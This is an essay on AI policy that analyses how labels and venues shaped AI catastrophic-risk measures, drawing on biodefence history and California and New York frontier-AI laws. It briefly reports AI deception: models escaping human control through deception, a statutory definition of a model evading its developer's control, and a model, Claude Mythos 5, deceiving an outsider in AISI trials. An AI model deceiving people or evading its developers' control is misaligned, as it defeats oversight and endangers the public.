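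Fifteen days after that post, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. In *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments and explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before they have a common standard to apply.

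By early December, the main measures stood as follows.

| Status | Measures |
|---|---|
| Law | Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois; the EU's AI Act |
| Voluntary | The White House Accord |
| Bills that Congress had not passed | The Hawley–Blumenthal bill; the FRONTIER Act |
| Drafts and outlines | The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft; the SAFE AI Act |

All the laws on this list date from before September. The surge had produced a new agreement, deadlines and many proposals, but no federal requirement that developers prevent a catastrophe. This is roughly what we would expect if each institution has its own threshold for acting. A president can sign an accord with a few willing companies in two weeks, but passing a law also requires the consent of people who are unwilling.

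The Accord could hinder a later law. In the model, a partial response reduces the pressure for further action, and a reluctant senator can now suggest waiting for the auditors' findings. But the audits might also uncover problems that revive the demand for binding rules.

### Whether the public leads Congress

The September surge began among industry insiders and spread to the public and Congress within about a week, so it is hard to tell who led whom. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tried to answer that question for 2017 to 2019. Schiff used about 4.9 million public messages on Twitter with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 articles in the New York Times. Keyword lists were used to record whether each message or article discussed innovation and the economy, ethics, or international competition, and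 a single message could count under more than one heading.

Schiff then tested whether Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did. A rise of one standard deviation in public messages was associated with about 1.5 more messages from Congress, which usually posted 6.7 a week.

| Subject of the messages | Rise in messages from Congress | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22% | Yes |
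| Innovation and the economy | 20% | Yes |
| Ethics | 13% | No |
| International competition | 4% | No |

A second analysis, which tested for delayed effects and included the newspaper along with the public and Congress, showed the same pattern. Public discussion explained about 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and Congress had hardly any influence on the public.

Schiff concluded that the public leads policymakers' attention only when it discusses AI in general or its economic side. Schiff compared the public's economic messages only with policymakers' economic messages, and did the same for ethical messages, so the study cannot show whether a campaign about jobs would also draw policymakers' attention to other concerns.

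It also doesn't show that the public has no influence on ethics, because Congress posted only about two messages a week on the subject, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. The share of Congress's AI messages that mentioned ethics still rose from almost nothing to about half over the three years. Something other than Twitter users must have driven most of that growth, possibly academics and campaign groups. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found that academics had written 31 of 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI, while politicians had written 14.

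People who used the hashtag #AI before ChatGPT were probably keener on technology than most voters. They and Congress may also have been reacting to the same news in the same week. The study had no category for catastrophic risk, which was not yet a common subject. Its most relevant result for advocates is that general public interest in AI can get Congress's attention without getting it to take up a particular concern. That happened again in September 2026, when one response to the extinction warnings was a new House caucus for small AI businesses.

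### Bursts without dates

Because the theory predicts bursts but not their date or direction, it is difficult to refute with any one case. Friction would explain why AI policy stayed still, and pressure passing the threshold would explain any sudden change, whether Congress adopted licensing or every AI rule was repealed.

Baumgartner and colleagues accept that nobody can say how bad a problem must get before a government responds, because the threshold changes. During the "war on terror", American officials were more willing to take up any issue connected with terrorism. A war or an economic crisis makes it harder to interest officials in anything else. A government may also ignore a problem because its victims vote for the other party.

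Defenders of the theory reply that it predicts how the sizes of changes are distributed. Similarly, geologists cannot predict when the next earthquake will happen, but they know that small ones vastly outnumber large ones and roughly by how much. The theory would have failed if changes in government budgets had followed a bell curve, but they have not done so in any country where researchers have checked.

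This reply is of limited help for AI because the statistical argument requires many unrelated problems over a long period. Baumgartner and colleagues warn that it does not apply to a single policy area, so a few years of AI policy cannot confirm or refute it.

The theory is more useful for judging which responses a burst favours. Officials are more likely to adopt a measure if it fits the prevailing image of the issue and if a willing venue can act with little friction. Chatham House takes a similar view of crises, arguing that their results depend on how people frame the event, who has legitimate authority, whether procedures for coordination already exist, and whether the main actors' incentives align. In both AI surges, the quickest results came from heads of government who did not have to wait for a legislature: a summit, a testing institute, an executive order and a voluntary accord.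 The main exception is the EU's AI Act, a binding law with rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, so when ChatGPT appeared, legislators already had a bill to which they could add those rules.

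## What happens to a measure after it is adopted under another label

A bill like the EU's AI Act can change a great deal before it passes, but laws and agencies also keep changing after adoption, usually with much less publicity. The early Labour Party, for example, wanted to abolish the British House of Lords, but governments instead reduced its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary members around the end of the century. The chamber, which had protected landowners, ended up defending civil liberties. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, use this example to argue that political scientists pay too much attention to sudden breaks and overlook small changes that add up.

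### Four ways a measure can change

Mahoney and Thelen describe four kinds of gradual change, following a scheme that Wolfgang Streeck and Thelen published in 2005. These can be illustrated with a hypothetical law that makes developers report dangerous behaviour by any AI model they trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

- Drift: the rules stay the same, but circumstances change and so does the rules' effect. Developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, and the law covers fewer of them each year.
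- Layering: legislators add new rules on top of the old ones or beside them. Congress tells the office that receives the reports to track foreign theft of AI models as well, and theft soon takes up most of its time.
- Conversion: officials put the existing rules to new ends. A new administration uses the reports mainly to see which American companies are ahead of China's.
- Displacement: new rules replace the old ones. Congress repeals the law and asks companies to follow a voluntary code.

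Mahoney and Thelen think the most likely kind of change depends on how easily the measure's defenders can block changes and how much discretion officials have in interpreting or enforcing the measure.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block changes | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block changes | Displacement | Conversion |

Defenders with a veto can stop a repeal or an open change of purpose. Drift is harder to stop, because keeping an old rule effective takes a new decision, which opponents may be able to block. To keep our imaginary law from drifting, its supporters would have to win a vote to lower the computing threshold, and opponents could let it drift just by preventing that vote. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) calls the two processes in its title "hidden faces of institutional change".

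Later changes can also strengthen a measure. In 1964 the US Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which was weak more or less by design. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly. The result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. People who settle for a weak AI office can reasonably hope for something similar, but the office may lack allies who are ready to sue, as the commission's were.

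### Which reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major American reforms after they passed, including tax reform, airline deregulation and emissions trading. He said in an interview with the Niskanen Center that reforms tend to last when they create groups with a stake in them. Reforms are also helped when companies or consumers make investments they would lose if the policy ended, and when the reform divides its opponents or weakens the institutions those opponents rely on.

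Patashnik cites research finding that government programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade and that about 15% end within 20 years. Parts of a law can also be repealed while the rest survives. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, is still in force, but Congress repealed its tax on expensive health plans and abolished its board for controlling costs. The economists who helped design the law had considered such provisions among the most important for holding down spending.

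One of Patashnik's warning signs is a policy whose benefits are spread thinly over many people while its costs fall heavily on a few. Most catastrophic-risk measures fit this description, because everyone gains a little from a lower chance of disaster, nobody sees the disasters that are prevented, and a handful of developers bear the costs. Mandatory audits might do better because they would create a profession that depends on them. But supporters should not count on this, since Galvin and Thurston argue in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool* that policies often fail to generate their own political support.

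### Why the label still matters after adoption

A label also affects which groups gain a stake in the measure. If Congress funds AI testing as a defence against China, military contractors will probably sell the tests. If it funds testing to protect children, the money may go to child psychologists and makers of age-checking software. Each group will later defend the part of the programme it works on.

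Officials also build the label into the measure itself, in four places:

- Stated purpose: officials and judges consult it when the text is unclear or something unexpected happens.
- Budget line: the account that pays for a programme comes with limits on what the money can buy.
- Overseers: a defence committee and a health committee will ask the same agency different questions.
- Measure of success: managers concentrate on the results their overseers count, such as doses bought or foreign models tested.

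Officials may take a label literally for years, even if advocates used it only to win a vote. Earlier programmes against catastrophic risks provide better evidence of this than AI policy does, because some are more than 20 years old.

### Epidemics as a form of terrorism

In the 1990s, a group of scientists and security officials began to warn that the United States was unprepared for a biological attack. They included Donald Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's eradication of smallpox. The sociologist Andrew Lakoff writes in *Unprepared* that they wanted much more money for biomedical research and public health departments. But defence strategists were not used to treating disease as a security matter, and a mass biological attack had never happened.

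Henderson's centre at Johns Hopkins University and two other organisations staged an exercise called Dark Winter in June 2001 to persuade officials. Twelve public figures acted as the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. The designers studied 34 European outbreaks and chose the transmission rate of a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia because it would make the crisis escalate. The vaccine ran out, and no decision by the players could have averted disaster. The organisers later briefed Vice President Dick Cheney and leading members of Congress.

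After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress passed a bioterrorism law in 2002 and the Project BioShield Act in 2004. Companies had little reason to develop an anthrax treatment that almost nobody would buy, so BioShield let the government promise to buy a product up to eight years before delivery, a limit later raised to ten. Congress set aside about $5.6 billion for the first ten years. The health department could spend it only on products against chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents that the Department of Homeland Security considered a "material threat" to national security.

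The department's purchases had reached $3.3 billion by 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*.

| Threat | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Anthrax | 1,456 |
| Smallpox | 1,085 |
| Botulism | 476 |
| Radiation | 234 |
| Nerve agents | 58 |

Anthrax and smallpox accounted for more than three quarters of the total. None of the money in the table went to products for influenza or coronaviruses, although SARS, a coronavirus disease, had spread internationally in 2003, the year before the Act passed. Congress withdrew or redirected a further $2.3 billion. Most of that paid for developing more products against the same kinds of attack, but $137 million went to pandemic influenza and $304 million to basic research that included emerging diseases.

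The programme also had trouble with its main purchase, a new anthrax vaccine for which it promised the company VaxGen $879 million in 2004. The health department cancelled the contract two years later, after VaxGen missed a critical milestone, according to *Project Bioshield* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. The department spent $700 million of BioShield money on the existing vaccine from another company, Emergent BioSolutions.

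In March 2021, a New York Times investigation found that Emergent's vaccine had taken about half the budget of the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies. *Amid controversy, Biden cancels Emergent Biosolutions visit* (Buntz, 2021) puts the share at almost half over ten years, while *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* (Becker's Hospital Review) puts it at more than half. Emergent, which had lobbied for the purchases, is the kind of constituency that Patashnik says makes a policy last, but it preserved spending on one threat at the expense of supplies for others.

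### What the biodefence programmes neglected

Sharfstein and Lurie (2023), in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, describe health departments where the preparedness office had a closet full of expensive new computers while other divisions lost funding every year. Staff wrote plans and practised for smallpox and anthrax attacks. After the financial crisis of 2008, tens of thousands of public health workers lost their jobs, and nobody fixed the weaknesses in laboratories and data systems. Lurie ran the federal preparedness office under President Obama, so she knew the programmes from inside and shares some responsibility for them.

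In 2019 an international index ranked the United States first for readiness, with a score of 83.5 out of 100. COVID-19 had killed over a million Americans little more than two years after the pandemic began. Sharfstein and Lurie argue that preparedness programmes had rested on untested assumptions about how well ordinary health departments worked.

Lakoff traces the problem to how officials imagined a future emergency. *The generic biothreat, or, how we became unprepared* (Lakoff, 2008) describes how, over three decades, health and security officials had come to think about infectious disease in terms of preparedness as well as prevention. Under this approach, the main tasks are to detect an outbreak, contain it and distribute medical products. Lakoff told the SSRC, an American social science organisation, that this left out matters such as access to health care, trust in experts and cooperation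 between states and the federal government. These could not be stockpiled, but they affected how well the country coped once containment had failed.

The stockpile's contents reflected the attacks that planners had imagined. Lakoff observed in *Coronavirus* that in the spring of 2020 it held enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population but far too few masks and ventilators. In Lakoff's view, choosing what to store is a collective judgement about which dangers matter, and no calculation can settle it.

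Bioterrorism does not explain every shortage. In *Policy Lessons from the History of Pandemic Preparedness*, Busenberg found that the stockpile's supply of protective equipment had shrunk greatly in the years before COVID-19. Officials had failed to maintain it, which is closer to drift than to a mistake in the original plan. Sharfstein and Lurie also say that funding preparedness did not directly harm the rest of public health. Without the fear of terrorism, Congress might have spent less.

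### What biodefence delivered anyway

The programmes nevertheless helped with several diseases that terrorists had not spread. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security declared smallpox a material threat. Three years later, the health department gave the company Bavarian Nordic a contract to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. According to a presentation to the National Academies, regulators approved the vaccine in 2019 for both smallpox and mpox, a related disease. When mpox spread internationally in 2022, the United States already had an approved vaccine but not enough doses, because most of those it had bought earlier had expired.

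According to the federal preparedness office (ASPR, 2024), BioShield also supported an Ebola vaccine and treatment for outbreaks in Africa, and doctors used its botulism antitoxin to treat naturally occurring cases. ASPR's list of supported products includes a nasal spray for opioid overdoses and several treatments for burns. The office chose these examples for the programme's twentieth anniversary, so they omit the failures.

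BioShield's most widely useful part may have been the legal power it gave the government to allow the use of unapproved medical products in an emergency. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* describes this power as one of the Act's three main pillars. Congress had terrorism in mind, but the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* records that officials used the power for antiviral drugs, masks and diagnostic tests during the 2009 influenza pandemic. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached Americans by the same route in December 2020. Most of the original advocates would have welcomed this conversion.

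Congress also widened the programme by layering. In 2006, after a scare over avian influenza, it passed a law creating the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which runs BioShield's contracts but also covers natural epidemics. Sharfstein and Lurie say that powers dating from that law helped the government pay for several COVID-19 vaccines at once, and that mRNA technology was ready partly because of the search for better influenza vaccines. The bioterrorism label therefore explains only part of the success in 2020, since some of it came from money that Congress had provided openly for pandemics.

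The largest benefits came from things with several possible uses, such as contracting powers, emergency authorisations and vaccines that worked against related viruses. Bioterrorism funding did much less for the everyday work of health departments. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, an article on medicines and security policy, put American investment in civilian biodefence research since 2001 at around $79 billion. Spending that much was likely to produce something useful elsewhere, so a fair judgement would compare the benefits with what the same sum could have done for public health directly. That comparison is not possible, because Congress probably would not have provided the money for any other reason.

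### A law on global catastrophe in the defence bill

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022. Congress passed it as part of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2023. Legislators attach such measures to the defence bill because it nearly always becomes law. This did not change the Act's purpose, which is clear from its title. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and existential risk as the potential for human extinction.

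The Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess these risks, report to Congress within a year, and report again every ten years. They also had to add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to federal emergency plans, test it in an exercise, and recommend improvements.

The main public result has been *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which RAND, a research organisation, prepared for the Department of Homeland Security and published in October 2024, about ten months after the report to Congress was due. It examined AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. The researchers concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. An official assessment that discusses AI alongside nuclear war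 is useful because later advocates can cite it to officials who regard the danger from AI as science fiction.

The Act does little to protect against AI, since it places no duty on developers and gives nobody power to test or stop a model. Congress had given the job to disaster officials, so much of the Act concerns what to do after a disaster. FEMA can plan to feed and shelter people after a volcanic eruption or an AI-enabled attack on the power grid, but there is no obvious plan it could make for the permanent loss of control over an AI system.

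The ten-year cycle also makes drift likely. A 2024 assessment of supervolcanoes will still be mostly accurate in 2033, but one of AI was already out of date by 2026. Patashnik's account gives little reason to expect anyone to defend or update the Act, because no industry or profession depends on a report that appears once a decade. Opponents have no reason to repeal it either, since it places no burden on them.

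### Soviet weapons and a label that fitted

The Nunn-Lugar programme shows that a security label can keep a measure close to its aim. In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing, and its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons might have ended up with terrorists or unstable new governments. Senator Sam Nunn first worked with Representative Les Aspin on a plan to spend up to $1 billion from the defence budget on humanitarian aid and weapons dismantlement. They dropped it when colleagues objected to foreign aid. Nunn then joined the Republican senator Richard Lugar in proposing a narrower measure to help secure and destroy the weapons. The Senate approved it by 86 votes to 8 within weeks.

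The programme paid for dismantling missiles, destroying chemical munitions and converting or demolishing weapons factories. By 2013 the Pentagon counted about 7,600 strategic nuclear warheads that former Soviet states had deactivated with its help. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their nuclear weapons as part of wider diplomatic agreements, so the programme was only partly responsible for the result, though it paid for much of the physical work.

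The label worked because the advocates' aim and the official measure of success were nearly the same. The advocates wanted fewer weapons at risk, and the Pentagon could count weapons. *Global Health Security Capacity and Capability Measurement Framework* explains that US law requires the programme to measure its effect on threats. In the early years, a scorecard of destroyed missiles was a good way to do so. The overseers also understood the subject. Under BioShield, officials could count doses of anthrax vaccine, but they could learn little from the count about how the country would cope with an epidemic.

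Here too, the security label protected only part of the programme. In the mid-1990s Congress stopped funding officers' housing and the conversion of defence factories to civilian production. Critics considered both to be foreign aid, while supporters thought an officer with a home or an engineer with a civilian job would be less likely to sell a weapon.

As the original weapons disappeared, the programme took on new work. After 2003, the US government extended such efforts to Iraqi weapons scientists. *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005) Through Cooperative Bioengagement* describes a global enterprise that spends over $1 billion a year. In Kazakhstan, the Pentagon first accounted for biological weapons and retrained scientists, then built a central laboratory and funded research on animal diseases, according to *A Case History in Cooperative Biological Research*.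 Its biological work now covers germs that nobody is known to have tried to weaponize, as *Reassessing Biological Threats* notes.

This broader work may well prevent epidemics, but its success is harder to measure than that of the programme's earlier work on missiles. Defence funding also has a diplomatic drawback. In 2022 Russia falsely accused the United States of making biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories that the programme had supported. The accusation was easier to make because the money came from the Pentagon rather than a health ministry.

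### Two American AI measures from 2023

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The reporting duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too.

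The defence label did little to narrow the order's content. The order's reporting rule covered models that might make it easier to build biological weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks, or that might escape human control through deception. This coverage closely matched the concerns of advocates worried about catastrophe.

Two days after the order, the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a century-old agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute had no power to compel anyone. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models before and after release. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published the results of their joint tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude. The tests covered the model's abilities in biology, hacking,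 and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but had not finished it, and the reporting duties ended. The federal government has since relied largely on promises by the companies, including those in the White House Accord of September 2026.

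The institute lasted, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and said of the earlier approach that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

CAISI's published work shows a partial case of what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable than American ones, easier to trick into obeying malicious instructions, and more likely to repeat Chinese government narratives. The first two findings came from the kind of test the old institute might have run. The concern with Chinese narratives and American superiority fits the new mission much better. CAISI also kept testing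 American models, and OpenAI said that month that CAISI staff had found security flaws in the ChatGPT agent.

| | Reporting duties | AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Presidential order under the Defense Production Act | NIST's existing powers |
| Label | National defence | AI safety |
| Developers' participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| After January 2025 | Ended | Renamed and redirected |

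### Legal basis, label or party

The change of party explains why both measures were in danger in 2025. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and a President Harris would almost certainly have kept it. But the change also affected the institute, so it cannot explain why only one measure ended.

Judging by the labels, one would have expected the opposite result. The reporting duties had a defence purpose and rested on a defence law, while the institute had the unpopular word "safety" in its name. The defence label may even have made the reporting duties easier to attack, since critics had objected that Biden was stretching a law on wartime production to regulate software.

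The measures' legal basis explains more about why the institute survived and the reporting requirement didn't. The order told the Commerce Department to collect the reports, so that instruction ended when Trump revoked the order. The institute could continue under NIST's existing powers, and Congress had given it some money in 2024, so closing it would have taken a separate decision. But neither measure had its own statute. Lutnick could have shut the institute, and Trump could have issued a new order requiring similar reports, since the Defense Production Act was still in force.

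The new administration's decision not to close the institute probably had more to do with its usefulness and its supporters. In October 2024, more than 60 companies and organisations, including the largest AI developers, asked Congress to make the institute permanent. It gave developers free expert testing and a government partner that could help to set standards acceptable to them. The reporting duties had no comparable support in industry. Whittlestone notes that a government interested mainly in innovation can use such institutes to spot trends in technology, while one interested in security can use them to study foreign threats. A new administration could therefore use CAISI even if it was not concerned about catastrophic risk.

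Leicht thought in 2024 that AI safety institutes mostly got into trouble when governments linked them to more contentious policies. This was partly right, since the US AI Safety Institute lost its name and some of its purpose. But it survived the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI because it had a separate place inside NIST.

This explanation is tentative because it rests on only two measures, but two others are consistent with it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a statute in its own right, remained in force after the same election even though it had no strong supporters. A statute can evidently keep a measure in force without ensuring that anyone does much with it.

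Britain's AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, seven months after Labour took office, so a label can change without a change of governing party. Ministers said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications and leave aside matters such as bias and freedom of speech. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research into keeping advanced AI under human control. The institute moved towards security as CAISI did, but British ministers still treated loss of control as a security problem.

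## What the theories predict for AI catastrophic-risk measures, and the record so far

Britain's AISI changed its name and kept working on loss of control, while Idaho's HB 118 lost its toughest requirement when its sponsor changed the argument for it. A useful theory should help predict which outcome will follow. Agenda-setting research supports at least six predictions about catastrophic-risk measures.

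| Prediction | Theory behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The instrument follows the label | Problem definition (Stone; Rochefort and Cobb) | A measure gets a new label and keeps the same duties |
| Legislators first drop the parts the label cannot justify | Problem definition, with Kingdon's criteria for survival | A part that suits the label goes before one that does not |
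| The venue's mission prevails in execution | Venue shopping (Baumgartner and Jones) | An agency gives catastrophic risk priority over its usual work |
| The label's opponents become the measure's opponents | Expansion of conflict (Schattschneider) | The same groups oppose the measure under any label |
| A burst enacts what is already drafted | Multiple streams; punctuated equilibrium | A newly devised remedy passes while finished drafts wait |
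| A measure lasts if a constituency depends on it, whatever its authors' motive | Policy feedback (Patashnik) | A measure with strong backers ends, or one with none stays effective |

The prediction about which parts of a bill get dropped rests on how legislators bargain. A sponsor who has spent months saying that the public deserves to know what AI developers are doing has an answer ready when an opponent attacks a reporting duty, but has prepared no defence of a power to shut a model down, so the shutdown power is the easiest part to give up.

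Anyone deriving predictions from these theories in December 2026 already knows how most of the cases turned out. A match with the record is therefore weaker evidence for a theory than a successful forecast would be, and failed predictions are more informative than matches.

### One bill under six labels

A hypothetical bill has five parts. Developers must hire outside auditors, report dangerous incidents, let employees speak to the authorities about dangers, and tell the government how much computing power they use to train large models. An official can also order a developer to halt a model. The table shows which parts each label can justify, and "partly" means that the label supports a narrower version.

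| Part | Transparency | Child protection | National defence | Competition with China | Data-center costs | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Compute reporting | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Power to halt a model | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |

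If policymakers treat AI as a child-protection issue, auditors would examine chatbots that minors use, and an official might take one off the market, but neither would have a reason to examine a model still inside a laboratory. Competition with China justifies auditing a developer's defences against theft. A town worried about its electricity supply has a reason to ask how many megawatts a data center uses, but not which models developers train there.

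A national-defence label can justify the most measures, although officials who value secrecy may not want employees talking. Officials have already used this label to stop one model, Fable 5, through an export-control order. A transparency label can justify every measure except the power to halt. The theory therefore predicts that a transparency bill will lose this power early and keep its other four parts.

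### California's two attempts

California offers something close to a test of these theories, because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, sponsored two bills about the same danger a year apart. Wiener openly promoted SB 1047 as protection against catastrophe, telling KQED that the question was whether to let large AI models make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon.

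The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill barred developers from releasing such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. It also required them to be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The attorney general could ask a court to halt a model, but no official could halt one directly.

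Both houses passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

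Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) called the bill "a light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". The committee still wanted annual audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. It had already reduced the shutdown requirement to a duty to disclose whether the developer could shut a model down. The law that Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto includes neither provision.

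The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They may not make misleading statements about any of this. SB 1047 had no separate duty to report on internal use, so the change of label added this duty as well as removing a great deal.

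Although SB 53 was framed as a transparency measure, it describes catastrophic risk at least as explicitly as the vetoed SB 1047 did. Its long definition includes a model "evading the control" of its developer, which SB 1047 had not listed as a separate danger. SB 53's remedies are much weaker, but it keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Newsom had criticised that way of selecting models in 2024 but accepted it in SB 53, so he probably objected less to the threshold than to the duties attached to it, unless the experts had changed his mind.

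Some provisions survived in name but lost much of their content. Under SB 1047, an incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of catastrophe. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception counts if it targets the developer's controls, seriously raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. In AISI's trials, Claude Mythos 5 deceived an outsider but did not injure anyone. Anthropic could plausibly have had to report that under SB 1047, but probably would not have to under SB 53.

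### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators worked on a similar bill in 2025. The version introduced in March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had provisions on audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and reports on the cost of the computing power used in training. It also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model's own criminal conduct.

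By June, when both houses had passed the revised *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), legislators had removed the audits, the computing reports and the whistleblower protection but kept the release ban, in a section headed "Transparency requirements". This is almost the reverse of what the theory predicts for a transparency bill. The texts don't record the legislators' reasons, but one possible reason is that an audit costs a developer money every year, while a ban that lets the developer judge its own model costs little until the attorney general sues.

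The sponsors had presented the bill as a safety measure as well as a transparency measure. In a press release, Gounardes (2025), the Senate sponsor, compared its safeguards to seatbelts and airbags in a car carrying a child. The release described the bill as a way to prevent "widespread harm and destruction". A bill described this way could pass a state legislature, as SB 1047 had the year before.

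The bill lost its release ban when it reached Governor Kathy Hochul. She reportedly threatened to veto it unless legislators replaced the whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators won back some of their provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that they would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the loss of the release ban as perhaps the most significant change.

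| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law 2025) | RAISE, March 2025 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, final 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Special whistleblower protection | All employees | Risk staff only | All employees | No | No |
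| Information on computing power | Checks on large customers | No | Yearly cost reports | No | No |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of computing cost | $1 million | 5% of computing cost | $10 million | $1 million |

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps the state's 72-hour deadline but adopts California's narrower definition of an incident. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers have to pay for the office and tell it who owns them, both familiar requirements in financial regulation. The department can also write further rules, so the law could become stricter without another vote in the legislature.

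### Data centers and local costs

Local opponents of data centers target the computing power behind AI, which transparency laws do not restrict. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local data center measures in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the centers in nearly every case. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents were concerned about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

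These complaints apply equally to a data center that trains frontier models and one that stores photographs. A developer can also meet the town's objections without changing its AI, by building its own power plant, recycling its water and keeping the air clean.

Whether the votes limit dangerous development or only move it depends on how easily developers can find other sites. Training takes a lot of electricity and many chips, but it does not have to happen in a particular town. Suppose a company plans 1,000 megawatts of capacity, loses 400 to local votes and replaces 300 elsewhere, leaving it with 900 megawatts, 10% less than planned. If better chips raise computing per megawatt by 40% a year, the company makes up the difference in just under four months.

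These figures are invented. The loss would grow if so many towns refused that replacement sites became scarce. A month after the vote, it is too early to measure how much capacity has moved and how much has disappeared. The company also decides what to cut, so it might train a smaller model, or train the one it wanted and give less computing power to its customers or safety researchers. A national moratorium like the one Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would stop developers from moving between states, but they could still build abroad, where American officials would find it harder to inspect a site or shut it down.

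### Chip controls and competition with China

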